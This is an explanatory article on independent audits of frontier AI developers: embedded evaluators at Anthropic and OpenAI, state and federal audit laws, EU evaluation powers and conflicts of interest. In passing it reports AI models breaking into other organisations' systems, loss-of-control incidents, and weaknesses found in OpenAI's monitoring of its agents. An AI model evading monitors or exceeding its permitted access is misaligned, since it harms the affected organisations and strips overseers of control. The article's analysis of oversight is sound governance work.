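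The table compares the best-documented agreement at each company. The terms for Apollo come from its own announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, and from press accounts including UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people; no end date reported | Six people for four months |
| Systems | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to the agreed claims |
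| Staff | Employees can talk to the team as they would to a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material that OpenAI withholds because sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a risk to intellectual property |
| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion |
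| Disclosure of redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Payment to the evaluator | None | Not reported |

OpenAI has promised Apollo not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unfavourable. The commitment is useful, but Apollo will sometimes have to take OpenAI's word for why it withheld or redacted something. If OpenAI says that sharing a dataset would be insecure, an outsider who hasn't seen the dataset can't easily disagree.

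Several critics objected that these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Staff are more likely to mention a broken safeguard in a casual message than in a document prepared for an assessor. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve or reject individual members of the assessors' teams. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledged METR's study will be less expansive than the one METR proposed in October.

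Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their relevance to important safety claims. A spokesperson said that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

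These are reasonable replies to the complaint about scope. Apollo may learn more from spending four months on four precise questions than from a general look at the company, and its reports will list the questions it couldn't answer. The replies are weaker on the complaint about the promise, because although OpenAI had no industry standard to follow, it did have Anthropic's example from a month earlier. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but concludes that the programme doesn't provide employee-level access.

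### What employees can tell an evaluator

Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week during training. Apollo could check the system's logs for a gap and report the shutdown if it found one that matched her account. Otherwise it would need an attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't report what the engineer had said.

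The rule has some merit, because employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and a company should have a chance to correct a mistake before the public reads it. However, a request for attestation could expose the source if only five people knew about the monitor. The engineer might also never reach Apollo in private, because the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on the approved list. In Prince William Sound, by contrast, workers at the oil terminal could take safety concerns straight to the citizens' council, which is how the council learned about some of the worst problems there.

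While OpenAI was finalising its contracts with assessors, it fired three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties.

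OpenAI disputed this description and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors. Talking to outsiders was part of Korbak's job, since he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Both may be, since an employee could share something that an evaluator needed but that company policy told the employee to protect. A developer can't let every employee decide alone which secrets to disclose. But if staff don't know what they may share, their safest course is to say nothing, and the evaluators will learn less than their contract allows. Clear written permission, like the instruction Anthropic gave its staff, should help. Employees would also need protection from retaliation if a manager later decided that they had said too much.

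### What the public gets to see

Two earlier projects show how much the terms of publication matter. In the first, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

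The researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had done so.

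There are good reasons to keep instructions for evading a monitor out of a public report. But readers of that summary could not tell whether OpenAI had removed such instructions, an embarrassing fact, or nothing. Apollo's right to discuss redactions is a clear improvement, and METR and Redwood had said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

In the second project, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It conducted about fifteen staff interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It was very uncertain about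 this estimate and would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Readers can examine part of the evidence. On an index that combines the results of many tests, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low or its models less closely tuned to such tests than its rivals'.

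METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. They published a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss, but they could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked them to hide.

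Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

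His argument is plausible for techniques that a rival could copy, but outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence concerns such techniques, and METR doesn't vouch for each redaction in its report. They have to rely on METR's judgement that the evidence supports the conclusion. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so a second group of experts would be useful.

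Under Anthropic's access terms, the public still learned something it would not otherwise have known. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. METR also had the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was only slightly under two. The company suspected this was too high but allowed that the true figure could exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

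In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also questions Anthropic's reading of its own early-warning threshold. METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less basis for that judgment.

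McCandlish said that this project began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information under the project's terms, whereas the October agreement restricts redactions to narrow categories. If one of those categories covers anything that might help a competitor, METR's future reports could have the same gaps, so the first few reports will be better evidence of how well the agreement works than its wording.

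### People and money

The evaluators have very little time compared with the amount of material. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks on its study of Anthropic's research, or about 28 weeks of one person's work on a single question. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits.

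The three researchers could not read all the records in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that such agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Small teams will probably need this kind of help more and more, as AI systems' logs grow faster than anyone can hire people to read them. Evaluators who use such agents have to check their own tools as well as the company's.

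Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, makes a similar objection to the Anthropic agreement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks six people can't audit a frontier developer, because employee-level access brings an employee's volume of documents. They would spend most of their time keeping up and would leave some areas unexamined. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot and judge Anthropic by whether the team grows as the company's models become more capable.

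Krell is right that six people can't give an opinion on the whole company, but they can investigate a few important questions thoroughly. Working inside the company helps them choose those questions and gives them evidence that short outside tests don't provide. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Records of what models did during training and everyday internal use are closer to the behaviour people worry about.

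Adding more evaluators would require more money. In August 2026 METR, which takes no payment from developers for its assessments, announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. This funding makes METR less likely to soften a report to save its budget, but METR still needs access that only the developers can provide.

Philanthropy on that scale won't be available to every evaluator. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model. The commercial alternatives have their own conflicts of interest. Anthropic has also engaged Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its models. Accenture has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude, so it benefits when Claude sells. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire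 for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator that a developer might buy has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

Companies also worry that evaluators' staff might carry secrets to a rival. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key for using publicly available models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets will attract more capable attackers, and it will have to spend some of its money on security.

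### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. A big bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so the examiners work inside it to spot dangers before they reach the public.

The biggest difference is legal power. In the United States, federal examiners can inspect all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. If they find an unsafe practice, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove the executives responsible. Banks can show examiners legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else, whereas METR can't see such documents at Anthropic. METR has access because Anthropic invited it. If Anthropic withheld a file, METR could report the refusal but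 couldn't force the company to hand the file over. New audit laws may change this for some developers.

A bank also cannot choose its examiner. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, charges them fees and hires the examiners itself. This resembles the pooled funding some people propose for AI assessors, with a government agency in charge of the pool.

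METR's advantage over bank examiners is that it can tell the public what it thinks of Anthropic, although it can't act on its findings. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, and a bank normally may not reveal its own rating, so the public has to trust the regulator to act on what the examiners find.

Krell argues that the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic because large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of experience. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, which employed roughly 260,000 people, or one examiner for every 4,000 employees. Anthropic would need 24,000 employees for METR's six evaluators to match that ratio. The ratio overstates the evaluators' coverage, though, since most bank employees do routine work under long-established rules, while a frontier developer may change its most important systems every few months.

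The larger team didn't prevent heavy losses either. That year, traders in JPMorgan's London office lost at least $6.2 billion. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had kept information from the OCC. The OCC had also failed to follow up on reports that the traders had repeatedly exceeded their risk limits, even though it had examiners inside the bank with the power to demand documents.

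Resident examiners may also come to share the bank's point of view. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision at its request and found that its staff were too deferential to banks. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, later secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. She said this was because she had refused to change a critical finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

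Embedded AI evaluators could face stronger pressures of this kind. They share offices with people from the same small research community, depend on their goodwill for information, and might later want to work for the company. Federal law makes senior bank examiners wait one year after leaving the regulator before they can take a job at a bank they recently examined, and developers could accept a similar rule in their contracts with evaluators. Regulators also rotate examiners between banks. Rotation would be harder for METR, because few people can do this work and each newcomer would need weeks or months to learn how Anthropic's systems work.

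## Audit laws for frontier developers

METR works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation, and the companies that accepted external audits in the White House Accord volunteered. Legislators have started to go further. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California will register auditors and give the most expert ones an official designation, but it doesn't require any developer to hire them. A bill in Congress would license auditors and require the very largest developers to use them. The European Union combines a voluntary code with a power to send in its own experts.

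### Regulatory markets

The California and federal bills resemble a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Under their plan, the government decides what outcome it wants, licenses private regulators to achieve it and requires each AI company to hire one of them.

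Suppose a government decides that self-driving cars may cause no more than one serious crash per 100 million miles. One private regulator might make its clients fit extra sensors, while another might monitor their driving data. Carmakers would pick whichever regulator suited them, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients' cars exceeded the crash limit. Officials would need to count crashes, but not to know which sensor works best.

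Fathom, a non-profit led by Andrew Freedman, promotes a voluntary version in which the private bodies are called independent verification organisations, or verifiers. In the early form of this plan, the incentive for developers to take part was some protection from lawsuits if their product passed. Fathom sponsored the California bill that would have put this into law.

### What became of California's multi-stakeholder organisations

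Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, originally proposed "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Under the version of 26 March 2025, California's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. McNerney's office described them as independent non-profit panels that would write and publish voluntary standards.

The text required less than the name suggested. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of that version, found that essentially any entity could apply and that the bill set no threshold for independence from the AI industry. Each organisation would have audited itself every year on its board, its funding and the representation of civil society in its work. The analysis mentions no seats reserved for consumers, workers or anyone else. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that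 probably only a handful of organisations, itself included, had the necessary expertise, so it hoped to do some of the certifying.

Certification would have protected developers and users from almost all claims for injury or property damage, except where they had caused the harm intentionally. The committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious faults and sends the cars out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not have won damages from the company or the developer. The staff also warned of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients.

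McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May version of the bill, in which a court would presume that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could present evidence that the developer had not.

A later version renamed the certifiers independent verification organisations and had a new state commission designate them. According to the California Legislature, a "multistakeholder partnership" became one of several kinds of body that could apply, along with private companies, non-profits and groups of universities.

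By June 2026, the stakeholders had moved from the verifiers to the commission itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists its seven proposed members:

- two people from businesses that develop or use AI, one large and one small
- an academic who studies AI safety
- a representative of civil society
- a representative of workers
- an accountant
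- the attorney general

This commission would have written the standards that auditors apply. Of all the versions, it came closest to a multi-stakeholder body, although politicians would have picked its members. The governor would have appointed most of them, and under the July amendments, legislative leaders would have chosen the civil society and worker representatives. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for fields as different as healthcare and transport.

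The legislature then dropped the commission. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. It must also consult "as appropriate" with organisations on a list that includes consumer, labour and civil society groups, but it doesn't have to give any of them a place in the working groups.

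In 2025 the Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill excluded industry from the certifying organisations. The final law guarantees company engineers, but not consumers, a place in the discussions. The working groups only advise, so California still consults stakeholders but has given up on a body in which they vote.

The idea of officially recognised private verifiers was kept. The agency must publish its criteria for designating them by January 2028, and it can suspend or remove a verifier for reasons such as a conflict of interest, poor cybersecurity or a misleading report. Clients may pay their verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each verifier has to report every year on its methods and funding, but not on the companies it has assessed.

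The law gives developers little reason to hire a verifier. It no longer includes protection from lawsuits, and a court must treat an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. A developer might still want an audit to reassure customers or prepare for a future mandate. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, expects such mandates to follow and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". The software industry group BSA worries that California's criteria will diverge from international standards and that companies will have to meet both.

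### A registry of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without joining a public registry. The definition in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a frontier developer follows its published safety framework would probably count, because California already requires the largest developers to comply with their own frameworks. A test of whether a model can write attack code probably wouldn't count on its own.

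Auditors have to tell the state which laws they audit against and what procedures they use, but they don't have to pass an examination. Their reports must list anything in scope that they didn't assess and any material gaps in their access. These disclosures would help a reader judge the audit, but the law guarantees the report only to the audited company, and nobody has to publish it or send it to the state.

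Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct on the agency's website, but they will struggle to do so without seeing any audit reports. Most complaints will probably come from auditors' own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

The independence rules weakened in one respect as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law restricts such jobs only while a person is working on the audit, so an auditor can apply for one as soon as the audit ends. The law also bars an audit firm from assigning anyone who was responsible for the audited matters at the company in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own rules instead, and the state accountancy board handles complaints about those accountants.

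Registration fees could burden small auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of running an earlier version of the registry at $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000. The state may charge less than the full cost, and probably should for non-profit evaluators.

An early version of California's 2025 frontier AI law would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, with the results going to the attorney general, but the legislature removed this requirement before passing the law. Business groups argued in a letter about AB 1405 that the supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent" and that the field had no comprehensive standards. California has responded by trying to create a supply of auditors before requiring audits. But few firms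 will train auditors if developers don't have to hire them.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois has required independent audits before it has any system for approving auditors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York, the other two states with frontier AI laws, requires them. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, SB 315.

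The law covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It concerns catastrophic risk, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines as a material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

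From 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing such risks and comply with it. The auditor checks whether they have done so and whether they have met related duties, such as sending the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The same part of the Act bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a thorough auditor would need to compare a developer's public claims with its internal evidence.

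The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good. Suppose a developer promises to block a model from helping with weapons only if the model scores above 90% on a test. If the model scores 85%, the developer can release it without the block and the auditor can report full compliance, even if 60% would have been a more sensible threshold. The 737 MAX shows how dangerous this can be, since Boeing and the FAA followed the established process when they certified it.

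Developers choose and pay their own auditors. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it's unclear whether a business partnership would count, such as the one between Anthropic and the owner of one of its evaluators. The audit section sets no limit on how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. These rules are looser than those for audits of large platforms in the EU, and they preserve the incentive that led Gujarat's pollution auditors to file false reports.

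The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require auditors to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits are a reasonable way to protect secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare hundreds of documents or defend a conclusion later. The section doesn't mention staff interviews or access to the models. An auditor could argue that a model counts as necessary material, but the legislature could have prevented that dispute by listing models explicitly.

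Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, but the audit section gives them no right to demand one. In the EU, by contrast, regulators receive the full report when a platform is audited.

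An audit that finds violations does not automatically lead to a penalty. The report must describe any material deviation from the law and recommend improvements, and the attorney general can then seek up to $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. One maximum penalty would be 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. They may worry more about publicity, if redactions don't remove too much of the report.

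### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. It would combine California's official recognition of verifiers with Illinois's requirement that developers use them. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an under secretary would license and oversee the verifiers. PolicyRisk explains that verifiers would have to show technical skill and independence from the AI industry, and could lose their licence for making a material misrepresentation or losing their independence.

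The bill would require a verifier only for "very large" frontier developers, which it identifies by thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. These developers would have to undergo an assessment at least every six months, promptly give the verifier access to unredacted materials, and meet deadlines after each assessment.

The verifier would have to answer a harder question than an auditor in Illinois. According to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, the verifier would decide whether the developer's framework, if properly followed, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, the verifier would have to say whether a 90% threshold was safe. This is the most important judgement to make, but the science isn't yet good enough for anyone to make it with much confidence.

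The penalties are also heavier, at up to $1 million per violation per day. BillTrack50 reports that the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override state laws that impose new auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting duties on developers. If it passed soon, it could displace the Illinois audit requirement before any audit had been done. Illinois's own law lets developers satisfy it by complying with a federal law that has equivalent audits.

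It is less clear how much of an assessment the public would see. The bill would require developers to publish their own transparency reports, with redactions. Under a discussion draft from June, a federal centre would have received the verifiers' results and published periodic aggregate summaries, which wouldn't have shown how any one company had done. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the draft would also have protected the verifiers from liability. That protection would have removed a reason for them to be careful, though without it some firms might refuse the work.

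Anthropic published a more open plan in June 2026. An independent evaluator would publish its own review of a developer's risk report and say whether it disagreed with the main claims and whether the redactions were appropriate. The evaluator could not disclose confidential information but would otherwise face few restrictions. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators.

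OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement but hasn't endorsed the whole bill. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, announced this at a meeting with lawmakers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. Others in the industry were less supportive, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

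The bill had not become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

### The European Union's code and its experts

The EU's 2024 AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. These developers must test their models and reduce the risks, but the Act doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor.

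The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further but applies only to companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks. A developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if the developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. Under the first exception, the developer makes the initial judgement that the model is safe enough, which outside evaluators might have challenged.

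The developer reports to the European Commission and includes any reports from its evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The evaluators test models. Unlike auditors in Illinois, they are not required to give an opinion on whether the developer has followed its safety framework.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself, either to investigate a systemic risk or because the developer's documents don't show whether the developer has complied. It can appoint independent experts to do this and require access to the model, including its source code. If the Commission or its experts find a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide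 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers have applied only since August 2026, so they have little track record.

Under the Act, two separate groups advise on this work. One is the scientific panel, which has up to 60 experts. The Commission selects them for their technical knowledge, and they must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a formal alert, which can lead to an evaluation. The Commission can appoint panel members or other experts to carry out evaluations.

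The advisory forum represents commercial and non-commercial interests, which the Commission must balance when it appoints members from industry, start-ups, small companies, civil society and academia. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do three European standards organisations. The forum meets at least twice a year and can write opinions when asked, but it cannot trigger an evaluation or inspect a model.

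With this separation, consumer advocates don't have to assess cybersecurity tests, and computer scientists don't have to speak for consumers. But it keeps the groups most likely to raise awkward questions away from the evidence. Unlike the citizens' council in Prince William Sound, the forum can't decide what the specialists investigate.

The table compares the five arrangements. The California column covers both of the state's new laws, and the FRONTIER Act column shows what would happen if the bill passed.

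| | California | Illinois | FRONTIER Act | EU code of practice | EU evaluation under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the auditor | A state agency registers auditors and designates verifiers | Nobody | A federal under secretary | Nobody | The Commission appoints experts directly |
| Who chooses | The client, if it wants an audit | The developer | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The developer | The Commission |
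| Who pays | The client | The developer | Apparently the developer | Not specified | The Commission |
| What the auditor may see | Whatever the client agrees to | All materials reasonably necessary | Unredacted materials | The model, with enough access to test it | The model, including source code |
| What the public sees | Details of the auditor and its methods | A summary and a redacted report | The developer's own reports, with redactions | A summary, if necessary to deal with the risks | No report required |
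| What can follow a bad result | Use as evidence in court | Up to $3 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or suspension in an emergency | Investigation by the Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model, and fines |

### The credit-rating objection

Developers choose their auditors in all of these arrangements except the Commission's own evaluations. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl thinks this makes a market of licensed verifiers "catastrophically flawed". His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

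Banks bundled loans and paid a credit rating agency to rate the bundle. If an analyst refused to give the top rating, the bank could take its business to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government recognition, much as licensed verifiers would, but they still competed on leniency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

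Scholl points out that a strict rating agency would have lost customers at once, while lenient agencies were penalized only about a decade later and never heavily enough to threaten their survival. Moody's, for instance, settled with US authorities in 2017 for about $864 million. He expects verifiers to do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost.

He also doubts that customers would demand better audits. A building's buyer wants strict fire inspections because a fire would destroy their own property. A company buying an AI model might prefer a lightly checked one with more features, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

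The objection is especially strong for catastrophic risks. In the example of self-driving cars, a government could count crashes and quickly learn which private regulator was too lenient. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might work for years without one. The government would learn that the verifier deserved to lose its licence only after a disaster.

Scholl was answering an earlier article in which Freedman argued that verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from politics. In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) made a broader case in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. They argue that the public knew about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. They support the FRONTIER Act because it would move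 expertise out of the developers and create a profession of independent verifiers.

Their article doesn't mention the rating agencies. It rightly argues that outside checks are better than self-assessment, but Scholl's complaint is about who hires the checkers.

Freedman and Hadfield point out that insurers could use verifiers' work to price the risks of frontier AI, which could help to answer him. An insurer that had to pay for a disaster would want a strict verifier and could refuse to rely on a lenient one. Verifiers would then have a customer who benefits when they report problems. This works only if developers are liable for the harm they cause, so the legal protection in the first version of SB 813 would have undermined it. It would also be less effective for the worst disasters, which could cost more than any insurer could pay.

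Taking the choice of verifier away from the developer would address the problem more directly. Scholl notes that people proposed random assignment for the rating agencies too. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a system for assigning them, but the SEC never adopted one. Scholl argues that random assignment would destroy the competition meant to make verifiers improve their methods.

I think he overstates this, because verifiers could still compete for the approval of whoever assigns the work. A government agency could give more assessments to the verifiers whose findings had held up best, just as Gujarat's auditors earned more for accurate readings. The agency would need a way to judge the work before a disaster did, perhaps by having a second verifier repeat some of the evaluations. The FRONTIER Act's grounds for revoking a licence cover dishonesty and lost independence, but an honest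 and formally independent verifier can still be too easily satisfied.

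## How competitive secrecy limits what AI can copy

Under Illinois's audit law, a developer can remove trade secrets from its auditor's report before publication, and large online platforms in the EU can remove confidential information from theirs. AI companies want this protection because a leak could help a rival, and for the same reason they often limit what auditors see. Drug makers and stockbrokers also have rivals, yet inspectors read their confidential files. AI developers face some unusual difficulties, but these are better reasons to limit who conducts an audit and what is published than to refuse an audit.

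### Five reasons to withhold information

A developer may withhold information because it would help competitors, is dangerous, concerns customers, is legally privileged or is embarrassing, and each reason calls for a different rule.

| Reason | Example | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value to rivals | Model architecture, training methods or the amount of computing used | Show auditors and regulators, and publish once the secret has lost its value |
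| Danger | A way past a safeguard | Show specialists and warn other developers, but keep it from the public while it remains dangerous |
| Customers' privacy | A user's conversations | Let auditors analyse them with names removed |
| Legal privilege | A lawyer's memo about an accident | Withhold the memo but disclose the facts |
| Embarrassment | A warning that managers ignored | Disclose |

The rules for commercial secrets and for dangerous information conflict over what competitors may learn. If a tester finds a phrase that gets past one developer's safeguards, other developers should hear about it quickly, because it may work on their models too. But competitors, above all, should not learn about a developer's cheaper training method. Redactions of commercial secrets could expire after a year or two, since the secrets lose their value once rivals catch up, while instructions for making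 a weapon stay dangerous.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so it covers a lawyer's memo about a failed safeguard but not the server logs. Companies under legal threat have a reason to claim that it covers the facts too. According to ITPro, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. What OpenAI tells an auditor about those incidents could be used in court.

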